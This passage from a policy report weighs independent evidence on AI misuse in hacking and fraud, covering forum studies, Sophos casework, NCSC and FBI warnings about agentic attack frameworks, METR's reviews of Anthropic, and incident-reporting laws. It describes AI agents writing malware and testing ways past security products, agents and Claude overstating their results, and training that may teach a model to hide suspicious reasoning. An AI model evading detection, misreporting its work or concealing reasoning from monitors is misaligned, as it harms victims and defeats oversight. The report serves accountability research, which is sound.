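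This conclusion relies heavily on an absence of evidence. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had made hacking much easier, people would have been selling tools and guides on the forums, as they did after earlier innovations. They acknowledge that successful criminals may keep quiet, and that open forums provide little evidence about closed groups. Their argument is also weaker for free tools. Anyone can download PentAGI, for example, so a market for it might never form even if it were very useful.

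*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark web forum Dread, divides the process into six stages and finds most discussion of AI at the stage where people build up their capabilities. In the two stages where criminals commit the fraud and extract the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 events involved AI, the first of them 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The study finds only partial support for the common claim that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, a fraudster explaining how to empty an account has little reason to mention that a chatbot wrote the first email, so AI use in the later stages was probably more common than the posts suggest.

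Sophos, a security company, also monitors criminal forums, but unlike the Cambridge researchers, it benefits from alarming findings. Its report *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes criminals who buy resold access to Claude and ChatGPT, advertise AI voice bots for phone scams, and try to recruit expert prompt writers. It also describes criminals who dismiss AI or fear that it will take their work. Because Sophos and the Cambridge group have different incentives, their agreement that adoption is gradual and contested is stronger evidence than agreement between two vendors would be.

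The sources differ somewhat on what is for sale. Sophos lists several hacking tools that sellers advertise as using AI. Criminals who sell tools have the same incentive to exaggerate as legitimate companies, and Sophos suspects that one seller mentioned Claude partly to look modern.

### Cases that investigators worked on

Sophos also draws on attacks that its staff investigated for customers. These incident-response records come from a vendor, but the victims have their own knowledge of what happened. In May 2026 Sophos discovered an unauthorised device in a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents on the device were writing malware and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. They had produced nearly 80 components and tried more than 70 ways to avoid detection. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

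The evidence of AI use in this case is about as strong as it can be, because the attacker left the agents' files where Sophos could examine them. According to the agents' notes, they had almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this. Sophos has a commercial interest in that judgement, although Claude had also exaggerated its results to the attackers in GTG-1002.

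Sophos concludes that AI is speeding up attacks rather than creating new kinds. It says that work in the May case took days when it would have taken a person weeks, but that comparison concerns one attacker, and nobody timed a person doing the same job. Sophos has a broader basis for saying that AI isn't creating new kinds of attack, since it handles thousands of incidents a year and has seen only limited evidence of entirely new types.

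Measuring how common AI-assisted attacks are would require knowing what share of those thousands of incidents involved AI. Sophos says that in many cases AI use leaves no trace in its data, and infers that the true number is probably higher than any vendor can prove. The inference is reasonable, but it suits a company that sells protection, and it doesn't establish how much higher the number is.

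### Official evidence from autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that responds to major cyberattacks, made two announcements in November that seem at first to conflict. On 3 November it forecast a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that companies were finding far more software flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC warned of AI-assisted attacks it had been seeing since September.

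Both announcements can be right, because attacks could increase without any use of the newly discovered flaws. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC explains that none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new. Attackers were finding old mistakes faster, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs.

The NCSC's evidence that these attacks involved AI is fairly strong. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs through which AI agents carry out a series of attack steps. The agency named six of these frameworks, including PentAGI and the most prominent, Artex. The size of the increase is much less clear, because "a marked rise" could mean a 30% increase or a tenfold one.

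The NCSC also said attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI developers' threat reports could miss much of this activity, which became known because victims reported it to a government agency.

In December the FBI published evidence that other organisations could check. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of any kind, so the title does not imply that the systems were unusually powerful. The FBI relied on its own investigations and on reports it received, and listed about 100 internet addresses connected with the attacks.

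The FBI also described traces that Artex can leave, such as the word "artex" in file names or in the label with which a program identifies itself to a website. Finding this word in an organisation's records is good evidence of an AI framework. The FBI's other signs are weaker, because an ordinary script can also send requests quickly or try a stolen password at once. A search for the label will miss careful attackers, who can change it. Some matches may also come from tests the organisation ordered, because Artex is designed for testing defences.

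*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not name the affected agencies or the attackers. The notice also gives no number of attacks, and CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Better recognition may explain part of the increase. The FBI had published an earlier notice about Artex on 13 November, eleven days before the NCSC reported a marked rise, so organisations that knew what to look for could identify attacks they would previously have recorded as ordinary break-ins. This cannot explain everything, since Artex had reportedly featured in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC and the FBI are not fully independent of each other, because their governments share intelligence, but each had information from victims and neither was simply repeating a vendor.

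Regulators' records provide a firmer count but a weaker link to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. The increase is very unlikely to be chance, but the only link to AI is that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. There may also have been fewer attacks than reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can oblige many of its customers to report a breach.

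Complaints to the police are less useful. The FBI's 2025 figures on complaints that mentioned AI depend on victims recognising that AI was used, and they predate the autumn attacks.

Governments have their own reasons to emphasise a threat. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) describes a speech that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, gave as the government announced £90 million for cyber defence. But Horne also said in that speech that the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed fairly steady since October 2025, which did little to strengthen the case for more money. The NCSC later said that good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This makes AI sound less frightening, but it also promotes the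 agency's own advice.

### Flaws found by AI

The warnings about Claude Mythos concerned a different danger, that AI would find many software flaws that attackers could use. VulnCheck, the company that audited Anthropic's list of flaws, looked for signs of this in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws disclosed in that period. Those 14 made up about 3% of the 495 exploited flaws VulnCheck counted.

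A count of 14 is small enough that chance could change it considerably, and a true rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2% would fit the data. The period also ended too early to be a good test, because Anthropic gave its partners Mythos in April and similar projects at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May.

A more serious limitation is that VulnCheck could count a flaw as AI-discovered only if someone had disclosed AI's role. Security researchers disclose it to get credit, and they normally report flaws so that the software's owner can fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. The 1.3% therefore mostly covers flaws that defenders found, and cannot show how often attackers use AI to find flaws.

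The CyberScoop article's headline, that the threat level has not changed, goes further than this evidence allows. VulnCheck also found that the average time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. AI may have helped attackers exploit published flaws faster, whoever found them, although VulnCheck's figures do not establish the cause. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits from the conclusion that most flaws, including those found by AI, are never exploited.

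### Which warnings the evidence supports

| Warning from vendors | Outside evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents can carry out many of the steps in a break-in | Supported by the NCSC and the FBI |
| AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper | Supported by the NCSC, and by Sophos's casework |
| AI is creating entirely new kinds of attack | Little support |
| AI turns novices into capable hackers | Little support up to July 2026; unclear since |
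| Flaws found by AI are driving attacks | Not supported up to June 2026; attackers' own discoveries unknown |
| Most ransomware attacks are driven by AI | Not measured |

Sources with different interests give consistent evidence on speed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to help them pursue those goals faster, more efficiently and at greater scale. Sophos reached much the same view from its customers' cases before the autumn rise.

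It is harder to tell how much AI helps novices. The Cambridge study ended in July, before the attacks that the NCSC and the FBI describe, so it does not contradict their accounts. The NCSC says that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but that the frameworks search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. A patient beginner might achieve more with such a framework than with the chatbots that disappointed forum users. To find out, researchers would need to know who carried out the autumn attacks and what those people could do before they used the frameworks. The FBI has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, but that does not show how skilled they were.

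The autumn attacks make Anthropic's 2025 warning look well founded, because many attackers now use AI agents in roughly the way it described. But they do not confirm the details of GTG-1002. Anthropic could still have been wrong about Claude's share of the work, the number of successful break-ins or the Chinese government's involvement. On those points, MITRE, CSIS and Sophos have only repeated or summarised Anthropic's account.

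The outside sources also concentrate on hacking and fraud. They contain almost nothing on the cases of biological misuse that Anthropic has reported, and little on the cases of government surveillance. Victims of such surveillance may never learn they were watched.

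## What an independent evidence base would need

Very little evidence on AI misuse is fully independent. Cambridge research on criminal forums comes close, but it covers only what criminals choose to post. The NCSC and the FBI hear from victims, but their autumn warnings included no count of AI-assisted attacks. AI developers, security firms, cloud providers and police forces already have much of the missing information in their records.

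### Seven requirements

Denominators would stop readers from mistaking better detection for more misuse. Anthropic, for example, did not report how many of the banned accounts in its study came from each half of the year. Every six months, a developer could publish how many accounts were active, how many its systems examined and how many it banned for each type of harm. A security firm could publish the number of break-ins it investigated and the number in which it found traces of AI.

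Those counts would need stable definitions. Without them, the number of "AI attacks" can rise because people apply the label more freely, as Siegel and colleagues did with ransomware. Journalists mistook Amazon's reports about old abuse files for reports of many new AI-made ones because the form had a single box marked "Generative AI". A better form would have separate questions on whether the offender used AI at all, whether AI carried out part of the offence, and whether the offence would have been impractical without it. An organisation that changes its definition should count one year under both the old and new versions, so readers can see how much of the change in the count comes from the new wording.

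Security firms have written little about activists, and data from victims who buy no protection would help fill that gap. Helplines, free sensors and surveys of randomly chosen people can supply some of it. Surveys are unreliable for estimating total losses because one false answer can add billions. They are better for counting victims, since one false answer in a survey of 1,000 people adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the estimated share of victims, though even that matters when the crime is rare.

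Developers could also publish random samples alongside their notable cases, so that readers don't take the notable cases as typical. Only one of Anthropic's 44 cases in September 2026 concerned fraud, and nobody outside the company knows whether fraud is that rare among the accounts it bans. If Anthropic classified 200 banned accounts chosen at random and 10% involved fraud, the true share would probably lie between 6% and 14%. To prevent the company from choosing convenient accounts, an outsider could supply the random numbers after the company had fixed the list of banned accounts.

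Independent researchers need access that does not depend on a company's consent. Otherwise, a company that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, and the published results come from companies with less to fear. The AI Security Institute could test Mythos only because Anthropic let it. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data from the largest online platforms, which cannot refuse merely because they dislike the question. But the law was written for social networks, online shops and search engines, not for AI models.

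Cloud companies are another possible source of evidence, because a few of them run most of the world's advanced models. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for sharing their data with independent monitors. They rate the chance of tracing an escaped AI system through its network connections as low for outsiders but high for anyone with a regulator's access. But some of the largest cloud companies also sell AI models, so their data would need checking too.

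Disclosure of funding would have helped readers of the MIT ransomware paper. It named the employer of two authors but apparently didn't mention that its lead author had an advisory role there. Full disclosure would also cover free services and job changes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI law, notes that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. Knowing this helps readers decide which recommendations to check most carefully, though it doesn't show that the contributors' advice was biased.

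Finally, researchers and companies need to publish null results, meaning searches that found nothing. Suppose 20 teams independently look for an effect that does not exist, each using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team gets a false alarm is 64%. If one team does, and only successful searches are published, readers will see one discovery and none of the 19 null results. Announcing each search beforehand would let others ask what became of it.

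### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

Even good records miss incidents. Capture-recapture, which an earlier section applied to two vendors' indicators of compromise, can estimate how many they miss, but it needs two lists whose compilers worked independently.

Suppose a government agency knows of 120 AI-assisted break-ins in a year, a group of developers knows of 80, and 16 are on both lists. The agency therefore knew of 16 of the developers' 80, or 20%. If it was equally likely to hear of any other break-in, its 120 cases are about 20% of the total:

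total = 120 × 80 ÷ 16 = 600

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 16 = 184 different break-ins, which leaves about 416 of the estimated 600 on neither list. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 16 matches, and the true total could be anywhere from about 400, which is still more than twice the number known, to about 1,000.

The estimate will be too low if one source copies the other. Suppose the developers read the agency's reports and add 20 of its cases to their own list. The developers' list grows to 100 and the overlap to 36, so the estimate falls to 120 × 100 ÷ 36, or about 333, even though the true number of cases hasn't changed. Incident databases and threat reports often draw on the same news stories, so comparing them in this way would make the record look far more complete than it is.

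Two sources can also produce too low an estimate without copying, if both notice the same prominent cases. Suppose that 100 of the 600 break-ins are at famous organisations and 500 at obscure ones:

| | Famous victims | Obscure victims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| On the agency's list | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| On the developers' list | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Expected on both lists | 30 | 3.6 | 33.6 |
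| Estimate | 100 | 500 | 286 |

The lists are as long as before, but they overlap more because both cover famous victims well. An estimate from the combined lists is less than half the true number. Estimating famous and other victims separately gives the right answer, but only because in this example fame is the only thing that affects whether a case gets noticed. In practice, other factors that nobody has recorded will also affect this. The estimate also leaves out break-ins that neither source could ever detect, such as a theft that the victim never notices and the perpetrator carries out using a model on a private computer.

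Other errors push the estimate up. Two sources that cover different groups, such as security firms with different customers, will have too few cases in common. The compilers may also fail to recognise the same incident under two descriptions. If they missed four of the 16 matches, the estimate would rise from 600 to 800. To avoid this, they would need to share victims' names and incident dates with each other, or at least with a third party that both trust to do the matching. A third independent list would help show whether the first two had influenced each other.

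### What medicine and aviation can teach

In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, on how commercial sponsorship affects studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if 60% of other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80% of sponsored studies would.

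The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on one of them, so a careful reader of a single study might find nothing wrong with it. Companies may partly have chosen to test products that were more likely to work, but they can also compare their product with a weak rival treatment or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

This evidence from medicine does not justify reducing the figures in threat reports by a quarter. Lundh and colleagues could calculate their ratios because medicine has thousands of studies, many without a commercial sponsor. Nearly everything known about the misuse of Claude comes from Anthropic, so there is no unsponsored research to compare it with. Drug trials also measure an outcome in both treated and untreated patients, whereas most threat reports describe selected cases.

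Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined what happened when researchers had to declare their plans in advance. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A public register of trials opened in 2000, and researchers began to state there which outcome they would measure. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Before the register opened, researchers could more easily try several outcomes and emphasise one that had improved.

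The comparison cannot prove that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart treatment had also improved by 2000, so new drugs had less room to do better. But the case is useful because a public agency funded the trials, and Kaplan and Irvin found no link between industry co-sponsorship and favourable results. Removing the commercial interest is therefore not enough, because researchers without one also prefer to discover something.

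Threat analysts can register in advance how they will count cases, even though they cannot register an attack before they discover it. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic could have announced that it would compare the risk scores of banned accounts in two half-years, with a fixed threshold and a fixed rule for excluding accounts. That would have made the same result more convincing.

Aviation shows how to collect reports of safety problems from people who would rather not disclose them. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

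The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

Even so, NASA warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to submit them. Airlines know exactly how many flights they operate, but dividing a voluntary count by that total still gives an unreliable rate. A similar system for AI would supply examples and early warnings, but a reliable count of incidents would have to come from elsewhere.

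AI misuse also differs from aviation in ways that affect reporting. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas a developer may lose little when a fraudster uses its model to rob a stranger. Misuse is easier to hide than a crash, and people planning more of it may read the reports to learn how to avoid detection. Pilots report as individuals, but their equivalents at an AI company are employees and contractors who may have agreed to keep its information confidential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, enforcement and the choice of who receives reports as separate decisions. An AI incident reporting system could therefore follow aviation in sending reports to a body that doesn't impose penalties, without relying on voluntary reports.

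### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks on an AI developer's safety claims have come from METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but that companies give it access to their models and a significant amount of free use. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether its models might cause a catastrophe. These reports mostly concern what a model might do by itself rather than how people might misuse it, and nobody appears to have reviewed a company's misuse figures in as much depth.

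Outside questions changed what Anthropic reported. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the reasoning that Claude writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first answered that training had penalised such reasoning only a negligible amount. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

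METR also tried to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR had interviewed one by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer is a very small sample. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power Anthropic had used for the newer model.

The sharpest disagreement was over a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them thought so. This was its main evidence when it concluded in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating scientific research.

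METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic got that result:

- Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, an earlier review that also discusses the survey, three of them had said it was likely and two that it was already possible.
- Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. It did not do the same with the 11 who had given reassuring ones, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.
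- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.
- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it.

METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It still agreed because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could do such research. A company's claim can therefore be right even when its evidence is poor, but only a reviewer with evidence of its own could have said so.

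METR's access also had limits. In March it relied on Anthropic's summary, as any other reader would have, and wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned only later, from correspondence with the company, that one of them had not.

Anthropic also had a general veto that would have let it stop METR from publishing either of the 2026 reviews. METR hopes to remove this veto. Anthropic did not use it, and required METR to change only the wording of one minor point in the March review, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published.

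METR negotiated better terms for a separate project that began in February 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies had no right to approve the text. But each could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions.

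METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. This admission is credible because it is against METR's interest. It also means that a weakness may exist even if the report doesn't mention it, so the omission is poor evidence that the weakness is absent.

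### Reporting laws, audits and subpoenas

Governments have begun to require some of what METR obtained by negotiation, but most of the information stops with officials.

| Arrangement | Who sees the data | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No routine publication of reports |
| California's law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals each year, first due on 1 January 2027 |
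| New York's law, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the financial regulator | Anonymised information from January 2028 |
| US law on critical infrastructure | CISA | Anonymised summaries, once the duty applies |
| US rule for listed companies | Investors and everyone else | A short notice about each serious cyberattack |
| White House accord | The auditor and the company | Nothing specified in the published deadlines |
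| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | The commission's staff | Usually only what emerges in a case or settlement |

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. These categories cover some misuse, but the authorities must protect confidential information, and the Act does not require them to publish the reports.

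California's law is narrower. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to CounselStack's copy of the legal definitions, most such incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would be below the damage threshold even if a single incident had caused them all.

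Under California's law, a cyberattack counts towards a catastrophe only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. People approved the important steps in the GTG-1002 campaign, so the law would probably not have covered it even if the damage had been enormous. The state's first annual report could therefore truthfully list no incidents after a year with many cases of AI-assisted fraud and hacking.

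The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report. New York's law partly closes this gap by requiring developers to report within 72 hours of learning facts that would give them a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The thresholds for a catastrophe are the same as California's, but the new office can make further rules, possibly including rules on publication. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

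California's reporting rules exempt individual incident reports from the state's public records law, according to CounselStack's copy of the rules. An annual report goes to the legislature and the governor. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to that report, so the public will probably be able to read it. But few companies are large enough for the law to affect them, so officials may have to keep the details vague to prevent readers from guessing which company had the incident.

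Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential website described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Outside evaluators have less protection than employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect them from retaliation for reporting a danger, although they are among the few outsiders who might discover one.

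AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with an incident reporting law. These state laws may not last, because *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state laws on AI.

American rules on reporting cyberattacks apply to the victims, whether or not AI was involved. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement starts only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. A separate 2023 rule gives companies listed on American stock exchanges four business days to announce an attack once they decide that it matters to investors. These reports could provide a firmer count of attacks than vendors do, but victims don't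 have to say whether the attacker used AI and often would not know.

The United States has also lost a body that investigated major attacks and published its findings. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, was loosely modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. In 2024 it reported that a Chinese break-in at Microsoft had been preventable. Microsoft had published an explanation of the break-in in September 2023. It told the board that November that the explanation was wrong, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese attacks on American phone companies.

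The board had weaknesses. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate, and several of its members worked for technology or security firms. But it published its full reports, which none of the newer arrangements does.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December under a White House accord signed in September 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The planned controls concern how models behave, for example whether they enter computer systems unexpectedly, so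 an auditor could do the job well without examining how many criminals use the models.

The Federal Trade Commission can obtain companies' records without their consent. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Because the commission polices deceptive business practices, it could compare a developer's public statements with its internal records. But the law generally keeps subpoenaed documents confidential, and investigators looking for a violation have little reason to produce statistics on misuse.

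### Objections

Publishing more could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold detection methods and unfixed flaws, but it hardly applies to the number of accounts banned for fraud. Some totals are sensitive, since a developer that admitted to catching only 5% of misuse could attract more of it. Officials or approved researchers could see such figures first and publish them later.

Outside evaluators might leak confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions cannot guarantee secrecy, but developers already trust outside firms with sensitive work. Anthropic, for example, gave about 50,000 people access to the platforms where contractors test its models.

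Privacy is a harder problem, because to learn how much misuse a developer overlooks, somebody has to examine ordinary accounts, which may contain conversations about illnesses, divorces or legal trouble. A model can do the first reading, as Claude did with the contractors' conversations, so that people read only what it flags and a small random sample of the rest. Researchers can also work inside the company's systems and take away only totals. Statistical agencies usually hide very small counts because readers might recognise the people behind them, but doing so for biological misuse, where there may be five cases in a year, would hide nearly all the data.

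Some of these requirements cost far more than others. If an analyst needs two hours to classify a banned account, a random sample of 200 takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. At $100 an hour, doing this twice a year would cost $80,000, less than the cheapest of the high-end threat intelligence subscriptions mentioned earlier. Searching random accounts for undetected misuse is much more expensive, because so few of them are malicious. Small developers could not afford this. Laws that apply only above a certain revenue would exempt them, but would also produce less evidence about their models.

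Companies may also disclose less if they are punished for it. Anthropic published its break-ins and its missing filters largely by choice, and a rival that saw the subpoenas and headlines that followed might decide to keep quiet. Aviation regulators address this problem by sparing people who report promptly from punishment. That is easier to defend for a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude than for a company whose product harmed other people. Compulsory reporting would prevent companies from legally withholding what they find, but it would also give them another reason not to look. Regulators would need to check how thoroughly each company searched as well as what it found.

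The last objection is that an auditor may come to serve the company that pays it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in longer-established industries. An evaluator that depends on donations may be too small to examine every developer. METR's experience also suggests that refusing a company's money does not remove the pressure to please it, because an evaluator still needs the company's permission to return.

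Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a way to reduce the pressure this put on auditors. A randomly chosen group of factories had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

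A second inspector can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two experts may disagree about whether a model is safe. This kind of check would suit counts of misuse better, because a second analyst could classify the same 200 accounts without seeing the first analyst's answers. Under the White House accord, each company will hire its own auditor.
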